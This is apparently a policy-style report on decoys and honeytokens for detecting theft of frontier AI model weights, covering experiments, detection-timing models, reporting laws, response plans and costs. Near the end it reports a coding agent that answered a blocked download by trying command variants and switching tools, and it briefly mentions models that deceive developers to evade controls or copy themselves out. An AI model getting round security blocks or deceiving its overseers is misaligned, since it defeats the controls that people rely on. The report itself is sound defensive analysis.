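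Together, the results are evidence against the claim that decoys stop working once attackers expect them. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that attackers who expect decoys will avoid the actions that set off an AI developer's few tripwires.

### How closely the testers resemble a state team

The testers were professionals with an average of eight years in security and four in breaking into networks. They placed their own skill at network penetration near the middle of the scale, with an average of 2.9 on a range from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). They also rated how well long-term imitation of a persistent adversary matched their usual work, and gave it 2.6 out of 5.

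The conditions were even further from those of a state operation. RAND's top class of attacker has 1,000 people and several years, while each tester worked alone and had at most a day to study any one network. Most of the testers usually worked in teams. Only 12% said their jobs normally lasted one or two days, and more than half said a week or longer. The testers did return for a second day, but on a new network and in a different experimental condition.

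Lack of time probably made the decoys look more effective than they would be against a state team. Testers with a day to report results will scan widely and try whatever might work, as the thousands of alerts per person suggest. A state team can wait and watch which machines the staff use. It can also exploit flaws that nobody else knows about, whereas the most popular attack in the study was one that Microsoft had already described. The testers also risked nothing by setting off an alert, since no defenders were responding and no government stood to lose its access.

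Other features of the study worked against the decoys. They were simple and nobody could break into them, so a tester who attacked one saw only failures. A more elaborate decoy could let an intruder in and keep them busy. The simulated network was also tidier than a real one, where old servers and odd settings might make real machines look suspicious. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues thought this tidiness might reduce the effect of a warning in particular.

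Nobody can say which set of differences matters more, because researchers can't recruit a state's best team for a controlled trial. A developer can reasonably conclude from Tularosa that expecting decoys is not enough to recognise them within a day, but the study doesn't show what happens after six months.

### False responses and disguised machines

Decoys can also sit inside a real machine. *The Moonraker Study*, by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, tested a defence that intercepted certain commands and returned false answers. Computer specialists had to carry out six techniques in sequence to steal data from a virtual network. Significantly fewer of those who faced deception finished the task, and those who did took longer. According to Ferguson-Walter, they spent 3.5 times as long trying to connect to decoys as they spent on real machines.

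This second experiment, which used a different kind of deception, supports the view that deception slows people down. It provides little evidence about attackers who expect deception, because the researchers didn't tell any participants about it.

The participants in another experiment, reported in *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (Aggarwal, Du and colleagues, 2021), did know that deception was possible, because the instructions warned them. All 48 had passed a short quiz on security, and most had computer science degrees, but none were professional attackers. They played a game called HackIT, in which they had an hour to steal files from a network of 20 real machines and 20 honeypots. They earned points for stealing from real machines and lost as many for stealing from honeypots. They also had an unreliable tool for detecting deception.

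One group faced honeypots with typical default settings, which differ from those of a well-kept real machine in ways an attacker can learn. A second group faced honeypots disguised as real machines. For a third group, the researchers also disguised the real machines as honeypots. Attackers on both disguised networks directed a significantly larger share of their attacks at honeypots than attackers on the default network. Disguising the real machines as well raised the share further, but not by enough to rule out chance (p = 0.25).

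The game's preset success rates may explain much of this. Attacks on default honeypots always worked, while attacks on disguised ones worked only 40% of the time. Attacks on real machines worked 40% of the time if the machines were ordinary and 80% if they were disguised. A player who needs several tries to get into a machine will record several attacks on it. If players chose machines at random and kept trying until they succeeded, honeypots would receive 29% of attacks in the default network, 50% with disguised honeypots and 67% with both disguises. Aggarwal and colleagues found the same order, which would appear even if the disguises fooled nobody.

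Their other measures fit this less flattering explanation. Neither the share of successful attacks that landed on honeypots nor the players' final scores differed significantly between the groups. So the experiment is weak evidence that disguise works, and even weaker evidence that a developer should make its real servers look fake. The advice to change a honeypot's default settings is still sensible, because anyone can download the common honeypot programs and examine them.

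### Automated attackers

Simulations can cheaply test many arrangements of decoys, but their results depend heavily on the rules they use. In *Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation* (2023), Reti, Elzer and colleagues sent three scripted attackers into simulated networks. In one comparison, two honeypots cut an attacker's chance of winning from 100% to below 40%, and ten cut it to below 10%.

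However, the attacker lost as soon as it broke into one honeypot, and the scripts could not recognise honeypots. Simple counting gives similar numbers. If a network has three targets and two honeypots, an attacker who picks machines blindly has a 60% chance of reaching a target before either honeypot, and a 10% chance of reaching all three. The simulation can help work out how many honeypots a given network needs if attackers can't recognise them and every alert stops the attack, but a sceptic disputes both assumptions.

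Walter, Ferguson-Walter and Ridley (2021), in *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense*, tested decoys against attacking programs that could learn. They added the decoys to a simulated network of nine machines and penalised the programs for touching them. Decoys early in the route stopped the attackers more effectively than decoys near the end. One attacker, which tried every credential it found as soon as it could, never took over the whole network when decoys were near its starting point. An attacker that used a simple form of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) did better than the others.

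This suggests that decoys work best on automated attackers that try everything and less well on those that can learn from mistakes. A real intruder rarely gets the thousands of practice runs that a simulated one does, though a state that knew the layout of a developer's network could build a copy to practise on.

None of these programs was a language model. Unlike a script, a language model can read a file name and consider whether a server looks too inviting. It may also lack the reactions that seem to have slowed the human testers. Tularosa's testers reported confusion and frustration, and Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that some kept attacking a decoy because they had already worked on it for so long. An AI agent might give up at once, or it might repeat the same attack many times and set off an alert each time.

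Researchers still need to test how language models treat a suspicious password, because neither Sysdig's planted instruction nor OpenAI's advice about honeytokens shows this. The obvious design is Tularosa's, with the same model attacking networks with and without decoys, and with and without a warning. Researchers could run the test hundreds of times at modest cost and repeat it for each new generation of models.

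### Routes that meet no decoy

The sceptic also assumes that attackers can choose a route without decoys. This is plausible even without experimental evidence, because a top-tier state attacker has at least three such routes.

A state might bribe or blackmail an employee who is allowed to copy the weights. That person has no reason to search for passwords or open strange folders, so more decoys would not help catch them, and the two-person rule is a better defense.

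A compromised supplier can let an attacker bypass the decoys by leaving little to explore. Software that manages a developer's machines needs a list of the real ones, and an attacker who controls that software can read the list. Tampered hardware inside a weight enclave may be next to the weights from the day it arrives.

Even a former employee who has no access to the weights could describe the research network well enough for a state team to go straight to the right server. The developer can limit this risk by telling only a few people where the decoys are and moving the decoys occasionally, but it can't hide the real servers from the researchers who use them every day.

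These routes limit what any deception programme can achieve. Suppose that 40% of top-tier operations take a route with no decoys and that decoys catch half of the rest. Decoys would then catch 30% of all operations, and adding more to the other routes could never raise that above 60%. These percentages are invented, but a developer can substitute its own estimates.

The same routes are also difficult to use. Recruiting an insider takes time and can fail in ways that alert the company, and a state may not have a compromised supplier in the right place. RAND estimates that the most capable states run only a handful of top-priority operations a year, which suggests that they can't do this for every target. Decoys can therefore make an attack harder without setting off an alert, if they force a state to use a scarce insider when it could otherwise have broken in remotely.

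### State intrusions on the public record

The best-known case of a decoy used against a foreign intelligence service began in 1986, when Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at a laboratory in Berkeley, California, looked into a 75-cent discrepancy in the accounts and found an intruder. He later filled a directory with invented documents about a missile defence project. The intruder, who was selling what he found to the KGB, spent so long reading them that investigators could trace him to West Germany. The decoy helped to identify an intruder whom Stoll had already detected.

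Ordinary monitoring also uncovered two of the most serious state intrusions of recent years. The security company FireEye discovered the SolarWinds operation in December 2020 while investigating a break-in of its own, after staff noticed an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account. In June 2023 the US State Department detected Storm-0558, a group linked to China, through unusual entries in its email logs. The group had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in, so it could open mailboxes without stealing a password. A planted password would not have helped detect it.

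Secrecy makes this record a poor guide to how often decoys catch spies, so their small part in it is weak evidence against them. A company that catches a spy with a decoy has good reasons not to say so, because the next spy would then know what to look for. About 90% of the organisations in the NCSC's trials would not say publicly that they use deception. Suppose victims discover 100 state intrusions, 20 of them through decoys, and publish half of the other 80 but only one of the 20 decoy cases. The public would see 40 ordinary discoveries and one involving a decoy, so decoys would appear to account for about 2% of discoveries when the true share is 20%.

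Secrecy hides failures too. An intruder who recognises a decoy and avoids it leaves no alert to report, and the victim may never know the decoy failed. Vendors have good reason to publicise successes when customers agree. Decoys also can't catch anyone at an organisation that never planted them, so a fair comparison would count only victims that had decoys in place. Without that count, we can't tell from the record whether decoys usually fail against state attackers or whether most victims had none.

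### Whether to announce the decoys

If belief in decoys slowed attackers by itself, a developer could save money by announcing a deception programme and planting very few decoys. The pilot study's third exercise is encouraging, because the team wasted much of its time hunting for decoys that weren't there. But Tularosa's larger test of the idea found no statistically significant effect.

Believing that decoys are present may still have an effect. Testers who were warned about decoys but faced none reported 4.8 successful exploits, compared with 8.4 for testers who had neither the warning nor decoys. Of the warned testers, 14% copied out valuable files, compared with 26% of the others. Reliably detecting a real difference of that size between the percentages would take about 170 people in each group, and Tularosa had 28 and 35.

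The warning may also have been too vague to change what testers believed. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues asked testers at the end of the day whether they thought there had been deception, and scored the answers from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Testers who had faced decoys averaged 3.6 and those who hadn't averaged 2.2. The warning made a much smaller difference, which could have been chance: testers who had been warned averaged 3.2 and those who hadn't averaged 2.6.

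An announcement is therefore a poor substitute for decoys, though it might add to their effect. Its value depends on what the attacker already believes. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (Zhu, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) describes models in which each side acts on its own, possibly mistaken, beliefs about the contest. A top state attacker probably assumes that a frontier developer has decoys, so a public statement would barely change its beliefs. A criminal group or a curious employee might take more notice.

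Whether to announce decoys also depends on their purpose. A developer that has a few fake credentials and wants intruders to use them is better off not announcing them, because the warned testers in the Tularosa study were half as likely to log in to a decoy. Announcing decoys is less risky for a developer that has them throughout its network and hopes to slow intruders down, since the warned testers who faced decoys made the least progress.

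In either case, the developer should not reveal the vendor, where the decoys are, or what triggers them, because the only testers known to have avoided detection had read the manual.

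## What earlier warning of weight theft is worth

When a decoy catches an intruder, the developer gains time, and the value of that time depends on how far the theft has got. An alert on the intruder's first day may let the developer stop the theft, but by a month later the weights may already have been copied.

### Before, during and after the copy

Before copying starts, the developer hasn't lost anything and has many ways to respond. If somebody tries a planted key, the security team can lock the accounts that could have read it, isolate the machine, replace the real keys stored nearby and, in a serious case, take the weights offline. It can also watch quietly to learn how the intruder got in. A state hacking team may have several ways back into the network, so closing the one that a decoy revealed may only prompt it to use another. However, copying could begin while the security team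 is watching.

During exfiltration, the most useful step is to cut the outbound connection, which works even if nobody knows who the thief is or how they got in. RAND assumed that the size of frontier models makes theft easier to monitor and prevent. Size helps most at this stage, because terabytes of outgoing data are hard to hide in a day's traffic.

A language model passes its input through all of its layers in turn, so if the connection is cut when a thief has copied only half of them, the copy is of little use without a lot of new training. But the compression method that Brown and colleagues tested works in rounds, so a thief who plans for an interruption could send a rough version of every layer first and the corrections later.

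Once a thief has finished copying a model's weights, the developer can't get the copy back. It may learn of the theft when someone tries a decoy password from the stolen files, when a forensic watermark turns up in someone else's model, or when a government agency notifies it. By then it can only decide how to protect its next model and how to respond to any use others make of the stolen one.

### The chance that a warning comes in time

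A simple model shows how these timings interact. The window is the time from the intruder's entry until they have a complete copy outside the network. Alerts arrive at random, with the same chance every day and an average wait of m days. The developer then needs r days to understand an alert and stop the theft. An alert is useful only if it arrives at least r days before the window closes, so the chance of stopping the theft is:

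P = 1 − exp(−(window − r) / m)

The exponential term is the chance that no alert arrives in time. With a 14-day window and a one-day response, the alert has to arrive within 13 days. The chance of stopping the theft is 1 − exp(−13/10), or 0.73, if the average wait for an alert is 10 days, and 0.35 if it is 30 days.

An egress limit changes the result much more than a better decoy would. A cap of 10 GB a day adds 200 days to the theft of a 2 TB model, extending the window to 214 days. Even with an average wait of 30 days, the chance of stopping the theft is over 0.99.

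Some attackers never touch a decoy. If their share is q, decoys can stop at most 1 − q of all thefts:

P = (1 − q) × (1 − exp(−(window − r) / m))

If 40% of attackers take a route without decoys, as in the earlier example, the chance of detection falls from over 0.99 to about 0.60. Employees who steal weights they have permission to read are among that 40%. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo said that a developer with 50 such employees, each 98% certain not to steal, would still face an almost two-thirds chance of a leak. Monitoring outgoing traffic isn't limited in the same way, because an insider who sends the weights over the network has to get them past the same boundary as anyone else.

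The model also assumes that the team recognises the alert as real and that its response works the first time. The 200 days depend on the thief sending the weights at full size. Compressing them 16-fold would cut the extra time to 12.5 days and lower the chance of stopping the theft with a 30-day wait from over 0.99 to 0.57.

The least realistic assumption is that alerts keep arriving at the same rate throughout. Intruders mostly touch decoys while they explore. Once they have found the weights and started a slow transfer, they may have no reason to open anything else. If all contact with decoys happens in the first 14 days, an average wait of 30 days for an alert gives a 0.37 chance of getting any alert, and no egress limit can raise that chance.

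The limit would still help a slow team. Without it, a team that takes ten days to respond can use only alerts from the first four days, so its chance of stopping the theft is 0.12. With the limit, the team can use an alert from any of the 14 days, which raises the chance to 0.37. Egress limits make warning more valuable under either assumption. But to get close to 0.99, a developer needs alerts that can still occur during the transfer, such as those from traffic monitoring or checks on the model's answers.

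### How long intruders stay hidden

Average waits of 10 or 30 days look optimistic for spies. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by the Google-owned security company in 2025. The median dwell time across all its cases was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers install on network equipment, averaged 393 days, close to the 14 months estimated for SolarWinds.

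The theft in the example takes 14 days. The overall median dwell time is also 14 days, but it measures how long intruders go undiscovered. A spy who finished copying the weights on day 14 and was discovered on day 122 would have had them for more than three months. Real dwell times are probably longer than Mandiant's figures, since Mandiant can't count intruders whom nobody found.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a post announcing the report, says BRICKSTORM lasts so long because devices such as routers store little evidence and can't run the usual security software. An intruder on one of these devices can also read passwords as they cross the network, without going near a workstation or server. A planted password that sits unused in a file never crosses the network, so this intruder wouldn't find it.

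If discovery were equally likely every day, the average wait would be the median divided by 0.69. The overall median of 14 days would correspond to an average of about 20 days, and the espionage median of 122 days to about 176. Decoys would therefore have to find spies about six times as fast as victims do now for the average wait to be 30 days.

Developers already have some monitoring, so the useful comparison is between monitoring alone and monitoring with decoys. The table adds decoys with an average wait of 30 days to three levels of existing monitoring. It keeps the one-day response and assumes that every attacker can touch a decoy and that alerts continue throughout the window.

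| Average wait with monitoring alone | Chance of stopping a 14-day theft, without and with decoys | Chance of stopping a 214-day theft, without and with decoys |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days (all of Mandiant's cases) | 0.48 → 0.66 | Over 0.99 in both cases |
| 176 days (espionage) | 0.07 → 0.40 | 0.70 → over 0.99 |
| 393 days (BRICKSTORM) | 0.03 → 0.37 | 0.42 → over 0.99 |

The egress limit makes some form of warning more valuable in every row, but it doesn't always make decoys more valuable. A developer with a tight limit gains almost nothing from decoys against intruders whom monitoring already finds in about three weeks. Against intruders who would otherwise stay hidden for a year, the limit raises the gain from decoys from 34 percentage points to 58. If 40% of attackers avoid decoys, those gains shrink to about 20 and 35 points. Decoys therefore add the most to an egress limit when intruders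 would otherwise stay hidden for a long time and don't avoid the decoys.

Many victims don't discover the break-in themselves. In 52% of Mandiant's cases the victim found the first evidence, up from 43% in 2024. An outsider told the victim in 34% of cases, and the attacker did in the other 14%. Attackers who announce themselves usually do so to demand money, and they did so in 44% of ransomware cases. A state that has copied a model's weights has no such reason to tell the victim. If we exclude the cases in which the attacker told the victim, an outsider did in about 40% of the rest.

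Outsiders also tend to warn victims late. According to a summary of Mandiant's figures reposted on longform.social, intruders had been inside for a median of 25 days when an outsider told the victim, and nine days when the victim found the intruder. These figures cover both criminals and spies, so they don't show how late an outsider's warning would be for an AI developer. If a state ran a stolen model on its own computers, outsiders would have little chance to notice, so they might never warn the developer.

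### The uses of a late warning

RAND considers it important to plan for the harm a stolen model could do, but its report doesn't cover the subject. A developer that learns of a completed theft can still close the route the thief used, and an intruder with lasting access could otherwise return for the next model. If a developer finishes a new model every six months, an intruder who stays for 393 days can steal the model they found on arrival and the next two. A warning 30 days after the first theft would usually let the developer protect both later models.

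The value of protecting the next model from theft depends on what the developer fears. In an economic race, protecting it preserves much of the developer's lead. But if the stolen model could already help somebody build a weapon, protecting its successors doesn't reduce that danger.

Telling the government may be the most useful response to the risk of misuse. An intelligence service might recognise the group from other break-ins and warn rival developers before the group reaches them. The developer can tell officials what the model could do in tests, so that they know which kinds of misuse to prepare for.

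The developer should also reconsider how it deploys the model. A thief with the weights can search on their own computers for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, then use those prompts against the public service. The developer may have to retrain the public version or replace it sooner than planned. If the developer has been withholding the stolen model because it is good at hacking, it could give access to selected defenders, who could look for the same software flaws as the thief. A full public release would be harder to justify, since criminals don't all have the model just because one state does.

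All these decisions depend on knowing what left the network. Mandiant warns that companies often keep their activity logs for only 90 days, which is too short to reconstruct an intrusion that lasted a year. Some intruders also erase logs. A victim that can't establish what the intruders took may have to assume and disclose the worst case. Mandiant recommends sending logs immediately to central, long-term storage and raising an alert if a machine unexpectedly stops sending them.

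A daily record of how much data crossed the boundary is especially useful, and an AI developer can keep one very cheaply. If hardware caps that amount, the developer can work out the most an intruder could have stolen. An intruder with 60 days of access under a cap of 10 GB a day could have taken at most 600 GB, which is less than a third of a 2 TB model at full size but more than enough for a copy compressed to 125 GB. Under a cap of 625 MB a day, the limit would be 37.5 GB. The developer could then rule out theft of the complete 125 GB copy, though a thief who compressed the model much further might still have all of it.

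### Thefts that a developer has to report

The frontier AI laws in California and New York require developers to report the theft of a model only in a narrow case. California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a "critical safety incident" to include unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration, that "results in death or bodily injury". If a government quietly copies a model and hurts nobody with it, the developer doesn't have to report the theft under this provision.

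New York originally planned a broader rule. According to the National Law Review, the version signed in 2025 listed theft of weights, unauthorised access to them and their accidental release as incidents to report within 72 hours. The earlier bill, as published by the New York State Senate, covered an incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which the theft of a dangerous model could do before anybody got hurt. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's injury condition instead. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment in March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

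The European Union's Code of Practice is broader. AI companies can sign this voluntary code as a way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches in which their model was involved, including the exfiltration of weights, even if nobody was injured. This covers ordinary theft, because the chapter's glossary defines exfiltration to include access or transfer by an "unauthorised actor", although the wording about the model's involvement better fits a model that copies itself out.

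| Rule | Must a developer report a theft that injures nobody? | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
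| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the developer has signed the code | Five days after it becomes aware of the model's involvement | The EU's AI Office |

Both American laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, the shorter deadline wouldn't apply to an otherwise harmless theft, because such a theft isn't a critical safety incident. Both laws cover a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, even when nobody is hurt, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore have to report a model that escaped by deceiving it, but not the theft of the same model by a foreign state. Other laws may still apply to the theft, and New York's act adds to those duties without replacing them.

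Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a law with substantially the same core requirements as those of the other two states, a 72-hour deadline, and duties that begin in January 2028. An amendment to the bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, used the same injury condition as California's law.

Better detection can bring a developer more reporting work, because these deadlines start only when it discovers or suspects an incident. Confidentiality reduces this disincentive to look for theft, since California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Under the EU code, a report is also not an admission of wrongdoing.

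Contact with a fake checkpoint would not count as weight theft under any of these rules, but it could give a signatory of the EU code reason to suspect that the intruder had also reached the real files. The code requires a report when a breach is reasonably likely. The first report can be incomplete, but the signatory has to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and file a final report within 60 days after that.

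### Who can cut the connection

Sceptics of early warning point out that an alert helps only if somebody is awake, believes it and has the authority to act on it. If the engineer on duty must first find an executive who can approve an outage, r may grow from minutes to days. A response can also stall before it reaches any engineer, as it did at Hugging Face.

How much a slow response costs depends on the stage of the theft. The table uses the 14-day window with no egress limit.

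| Time needed to respond | Chance of stopping the theft, average wait 10 days | Chance of stopping the theft, average wait 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 1 day | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| 5 days | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| 10 days | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 14 days or more | 0 | 0 |

Cutting the response time from a day to an hour barely helps in this example, because most alerts arrive while the thief still has days of work left. But a team that takes ten days to respond loses more than half of the benefit. The figures also don't show the worst case, in which the alert comes only when copying starts. Over the uncapped connection described earlier, the developer would then have less than half an hour, or under two minutes if the thief had compressed the weights. No human approval process is likely to be that fast, so the developer would need software that cuts the connection automatically.

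With a tight egress limit, the team has time to investigate and may be able to watch the intruder before acting. Under a cap of 10 GB a day, a week of watching lets the thief take at most 3.5% of a 2 TB model at full size, but up to 56% of a 125 GB compressed copy. A team that can't tell which copy the thief is sending should cut the connection first and investigate afterwards.

The objection therefore holds for developers that have no plan, but most of the preparation they need is inexpensive. A developer can decide in advance that any one on-call engineer may cut the outbound connection from the weight stores, and that restoring it takes two people. It can then practise its response. Mandiant advises companies to hire teams that imitate current attackers and to measure how long their own staff take to detect and respond. For a developer with decoys, this measurement would give a realistic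 value for r, and a surprise exercise at three in the morning would probably give a more realistic one than an exercise scheduled for noon.

Speed matters against criminals as well. Mandiant found that the median time between one group breaking in and handing access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The company therefore advises treating even minor alerts as signs of a larger attack. That is sensible for decoy alerts, but a developer that treats every one as an emergency will sometimes disrupt its own work over a false alarm.

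### False alarms that stop training

The most expensive disruption would be halting the training of a frontier model. For example, a $200 million run that lasts 100 days costs about $2 million a day. In the earlier illustration, tripwires caused 20 false alarms a year. If each one stopped training for a day, the developer would waste about $40 million a year.

A halt could still be worthwhile. In the same illustration, 2.4% of tripwire alerts were real, so a $2 million halt would pay for itself if stopping a real theft prevented a loss of more than about $82 million, or twice that if the halt worked only half the time. The training costs that RAND cited for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are similar, and they don't include any harm to the public. But few developers would accept 20 lost days a year, and engineers who had sat through several false alarms would press to have the decoys switched off.

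Usually the developer doesn't need to halt training at all. Exfiltration requires a way out, while a training run inside one data centre can generally continue without one. The response can grow with the evidence:

1. After any decoy alert, software blocks the account and machine involved and holds that machine's outgoing traffic. Most staff would not notice.
2. If the engineer on duty can't explain the contact within an hour, they stop all outgoing transfers from the systems that hold weights. Training continues.
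3. If there is evidence that an intruder controls machines in the training cluster, the team saves a checkpoint and halts the run.

If one false alarm in 20 reached the third step, the yearly cost of halted training would fall from $40 million to $2 million. The second step is harder for a developer whose training spans several sites, or whose customers use the same servers, because cutting the connection would interrupt training or customer service. Such a developer has a reason to separate these systems before installing decoys.

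With automatic responses, an intruder could also delay a rival's model by deliberately touching decoys to trigger a halt in training. The developer can reduce this risk by automating only the first step of the response and requiring a person to approve a halt.

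## What decoys cost to run inside an AI developer

A halted training run is the most expensive result of a false alarm, but decoys also cost money in an ordinary week. Staff have to design and place them, keep them believable as the real systems change, investigate their alerts and rehearse the response. For most developers, this work will cost much more than the software.

### Published prices

In April 2025 Thinkst listed five decoy machines, with unlimited honeytokens, at $7,500 a year. Vendr, a company that tracks what firms pay for software, puts the median at $9,945 a year, with a range of $5,100 to $11,800. Vendr's median and range come from only 12 purchases, and the buyers may be much smaller than a frontier developer. Vendr's older figures show an average of about $13,000 and a maximum of around $55,000. A developer could also use only Thinkst's free honeytokens.

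Large programmes are harder to price. Tracebit bases its fee on the size of the customer's environment, including the number of servers, laptops, user accounts and software builds, and doesn't charge per decoy. But an AI developer's agents may start many builds and short jobs, so the developer's fee could rise with the pace of its research even if it added no decoys.

A developer can also pay outsiders to run its decoys. NCC Group, a security company, sells a managed service built around Thinkst's products, with a console hosted on AWS. This saves staff time, but another company then knows where the decoys are, and an air-gapped network couldn't send alerts to the console. A developer that expects top-tier state attackers has good reason to run its decoys itself.

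### Staff time

Vendors publish prices more often than figures for the hours their customers spend on decoys, so the estimates below rest on assumptions that a developer can replace with its own. They cover two cases, a set of 20 tripwires and a programme of 1,000 decoys (100 machines and 900 honeytokens). Each decoy takes two hours to design and place and 15 minutes to check every quarter. Each causes one false alarm a year, as in the earlier examples, and each alert takes an hour to investigate. The team running the tripwires holds two half-day rehearsals a year with four people, and the team running the larger programme holds a rehearsal every month with eight.

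| First-year cost | 20 tripwires | 1,000 decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Design and placement | 40 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Quarterly checks | 20 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Investigating alerts | 20 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Rehearsals | 32 hours | 384 hours |
| Staff cost at $200 an hour | $22,400 | $876,800 |
| Thinkst's list price, with a 10% discount for the larger order | $7,500 | $135,000 |
| Total | About $30,000 | About $1 million |

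The tripwires take about three weeks of one person's time. The full programme takes the working time of two or three people, and keeping one person on duty at all hours would take about five people. A frontier developer probably already has a security team on call, so it may not need to hire all five, but the decoys will take some of that team's attention away from other work.

After the first year, tripwires that stay in place need 72 hours of work a year for checks, alerts and rehearsals, but a programme that replaces all its decoys every year has to repeat the design and placement work each time.

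Decoys take time to design because they have to fit their surroundings. If a company replaces its real keys every 90 days, a planted key that hasn't changed for two years stands out. A fake checkpoint needs a plausible name, size and date, and probably some training logs beside it. The security team may not know what researchers would find odd, so a researcher, whose time is also expensive, has to help.

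The estimate leaves out elaborate honeypots. Walter and colleagues note that simple decoys cost less to create and manage than honeypots, but give no figures. A convincing fake research cluster might need real AI chips. Renting one eight-chip server at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $140,000 a year. By contrast, storing a 2 TB fake checkpoint at $25 per terabyte per month would cost about $600 a year.

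### What sets off false alarms

Automatic tools cause many false alarms because they contact everything they can reach. A vulnerability scanner probes each machine on the network for weaknesses, much as an intruder would. Thinkst warns customers on its help page *Why am I seeing this?* that common scanners such as Nessus and Qualys can look like attackers. When its product recognises a scanner, it adds one alert covering the scanner's contacts with several services. Customers can then ignore the scanner's address.

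Inventory tools cause a similar problem. In *Honeypot and network collectors like Solarwinds or Auvik*, a discussion on Rapid7's forum, an administrator wrote that his systems team wanted an exception for a new tool that kept touching his honeypots. Another user suggested configuring the tool to skip the honeypots or, if that wasn't practical, configuring the honeypots' alert system to ignore the tool.

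If an AI developer sets its inventory tool to skip the honeypots, the tool's settings contain a list of them, and an intruder who reads it can avoid every one. Thinkst's *Excluding your Canaries in Microsoft Defender* gives instructions for creating such a list by looking up each decoy's address and excluding it from the company's records of vulnerable machines. The exclusions keep fake weaknesses from cluttering the security team's reports, but the team then has to guard the list as carefully as the decoys. The team can avoid the list by ignoring alerts from the tool's address, but an intruder using that address would then go unnoticed, so the exception should cover only the tool's normal contacts at their normal times.

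Routine backups can cause many false alerts on fake checkpoints. If a nightly backup reads five of them and every read raises an alert, the team will receive 1,825 alerts a year. Excluding the backup account would stop these alerts, but that account can also read all the real weights, which makes it valuable to a thief. WitFoo's *Filter Rules*, a set of filters for ordinary monitoring, handles backups by specifying the approved servers and the scheduled hours. A developer could do the same for decoys, and still raise an alert if the backup account read a fake checkpoint outside those hours.

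Search indexing sets off decoy documents in the same way, by opening each file to record its words. It also puts the decoy into employees' search results, so more people will come across it. The company's own searches for leaked passwords may set off a planted key by testing it, as the attacker's tool did at Grafana.

Researchers set off decoys less often than automatic tools do, but questioning them takes longer. Many can read folders outside their own projects, and a folder named after a model they don't recognize will interest some of them. If 500 researchers each open a decoy once in ten years, they will cause 50 alerts a year. *Honeypots for AI Agents* points out that somebody on a shared computer might also find a planted credential and try it for real work. Placing decoys in folders that only administrators can read would prevent most of these alerts, but the decoys would then miss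 intruders who never gain those permissions.

The action that sets off a decoy's alert matters as much as the decoy's location. In *Honeytoken alerts FP*, a discussion on Microsoft's forum, a customer said that alerts from decoy accounts had always been accurate during its penetration tests but had become "useless". Someone who apparently worked on the product replied that the alert should occur only when someone queried a decoy account specifically, not when a program listed every account, and that the alert would be split so that customers could exclude queries. An attempt to log in is much stronger evidence of an intrusion than a query, but a cautious intruder may never try to log in.

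### The developer's own AI agents

AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, are a new source of alerts. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at a time on its most-used internal platform, which is almost 11 million agent-days a year. Nobody has published how often such agents touch decoys, so the table uses three illustrative rates.

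| Rate of contact with decoys | Alerts a year | Alerts a week |
|---|---|---|
| One per million agent-days | 11 | 0.2 |
| One per 100,000 agent-days | 110 | 2 |
| One per 10,000 agent-days | 1,095 | 21 |

Mint reports that one of Anthropic's automatic monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. Decoys would add two cases a week at the middle rate and 21 at the highest. The same reviewers could probably handle the extra two.

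The middle rate may be optimistic. Anthropic's monitors also check agents' actions before they happen, and in August they blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. If those decisions all came from the 30,000 agents, there were about 2,300 blocked decisions per 100,000 agent-days. If even one in a hundred blocked decisions involved a decoy, the developer would receive about 2,500 alerts a year. But the blocked actions may have had nothing to do with passwords, and a monitor that stops an agent before it tries a key also prevents the decoy's alert.

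If 20 tripwires produce 110 agent alerts a year, 1,000 decoys could produce about 5,500, or 15 a day. Investigating each for an hour would take three more people, which would more than double the staff time estimated earlier for a full programme.

Evidence from ordinary companies suggests that AI agents do try to access credentials. For *When AI agents look like attackers*, the security company Sophos examined one week of alerts from customers' Windows computers in June 2026. Counted by machine, rules about credential access accounted for 56% of the cases in which its software blocked something an AI agent had started. One widely used add-on decrypted saved browser data so that an agent could operate a browser. Sophos considered this almost certainly harmless, but thieves do the same to steal passwords.

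Sophos also watched OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, try to download an ordinary Python installer. When the security software blocked one download tool, the agent tried variations of the command and then switched to another tool. An agent that similarly responds to a failed login by trying the next key it can find will eventually try a decoy. But Sophos was using rules for spotting suspicious behaviour, not honeytokens, and it says the shift in what its rules catch is "not large yet". No company appears to have published a case in which its own well-behaved agent set off a honeytoken.

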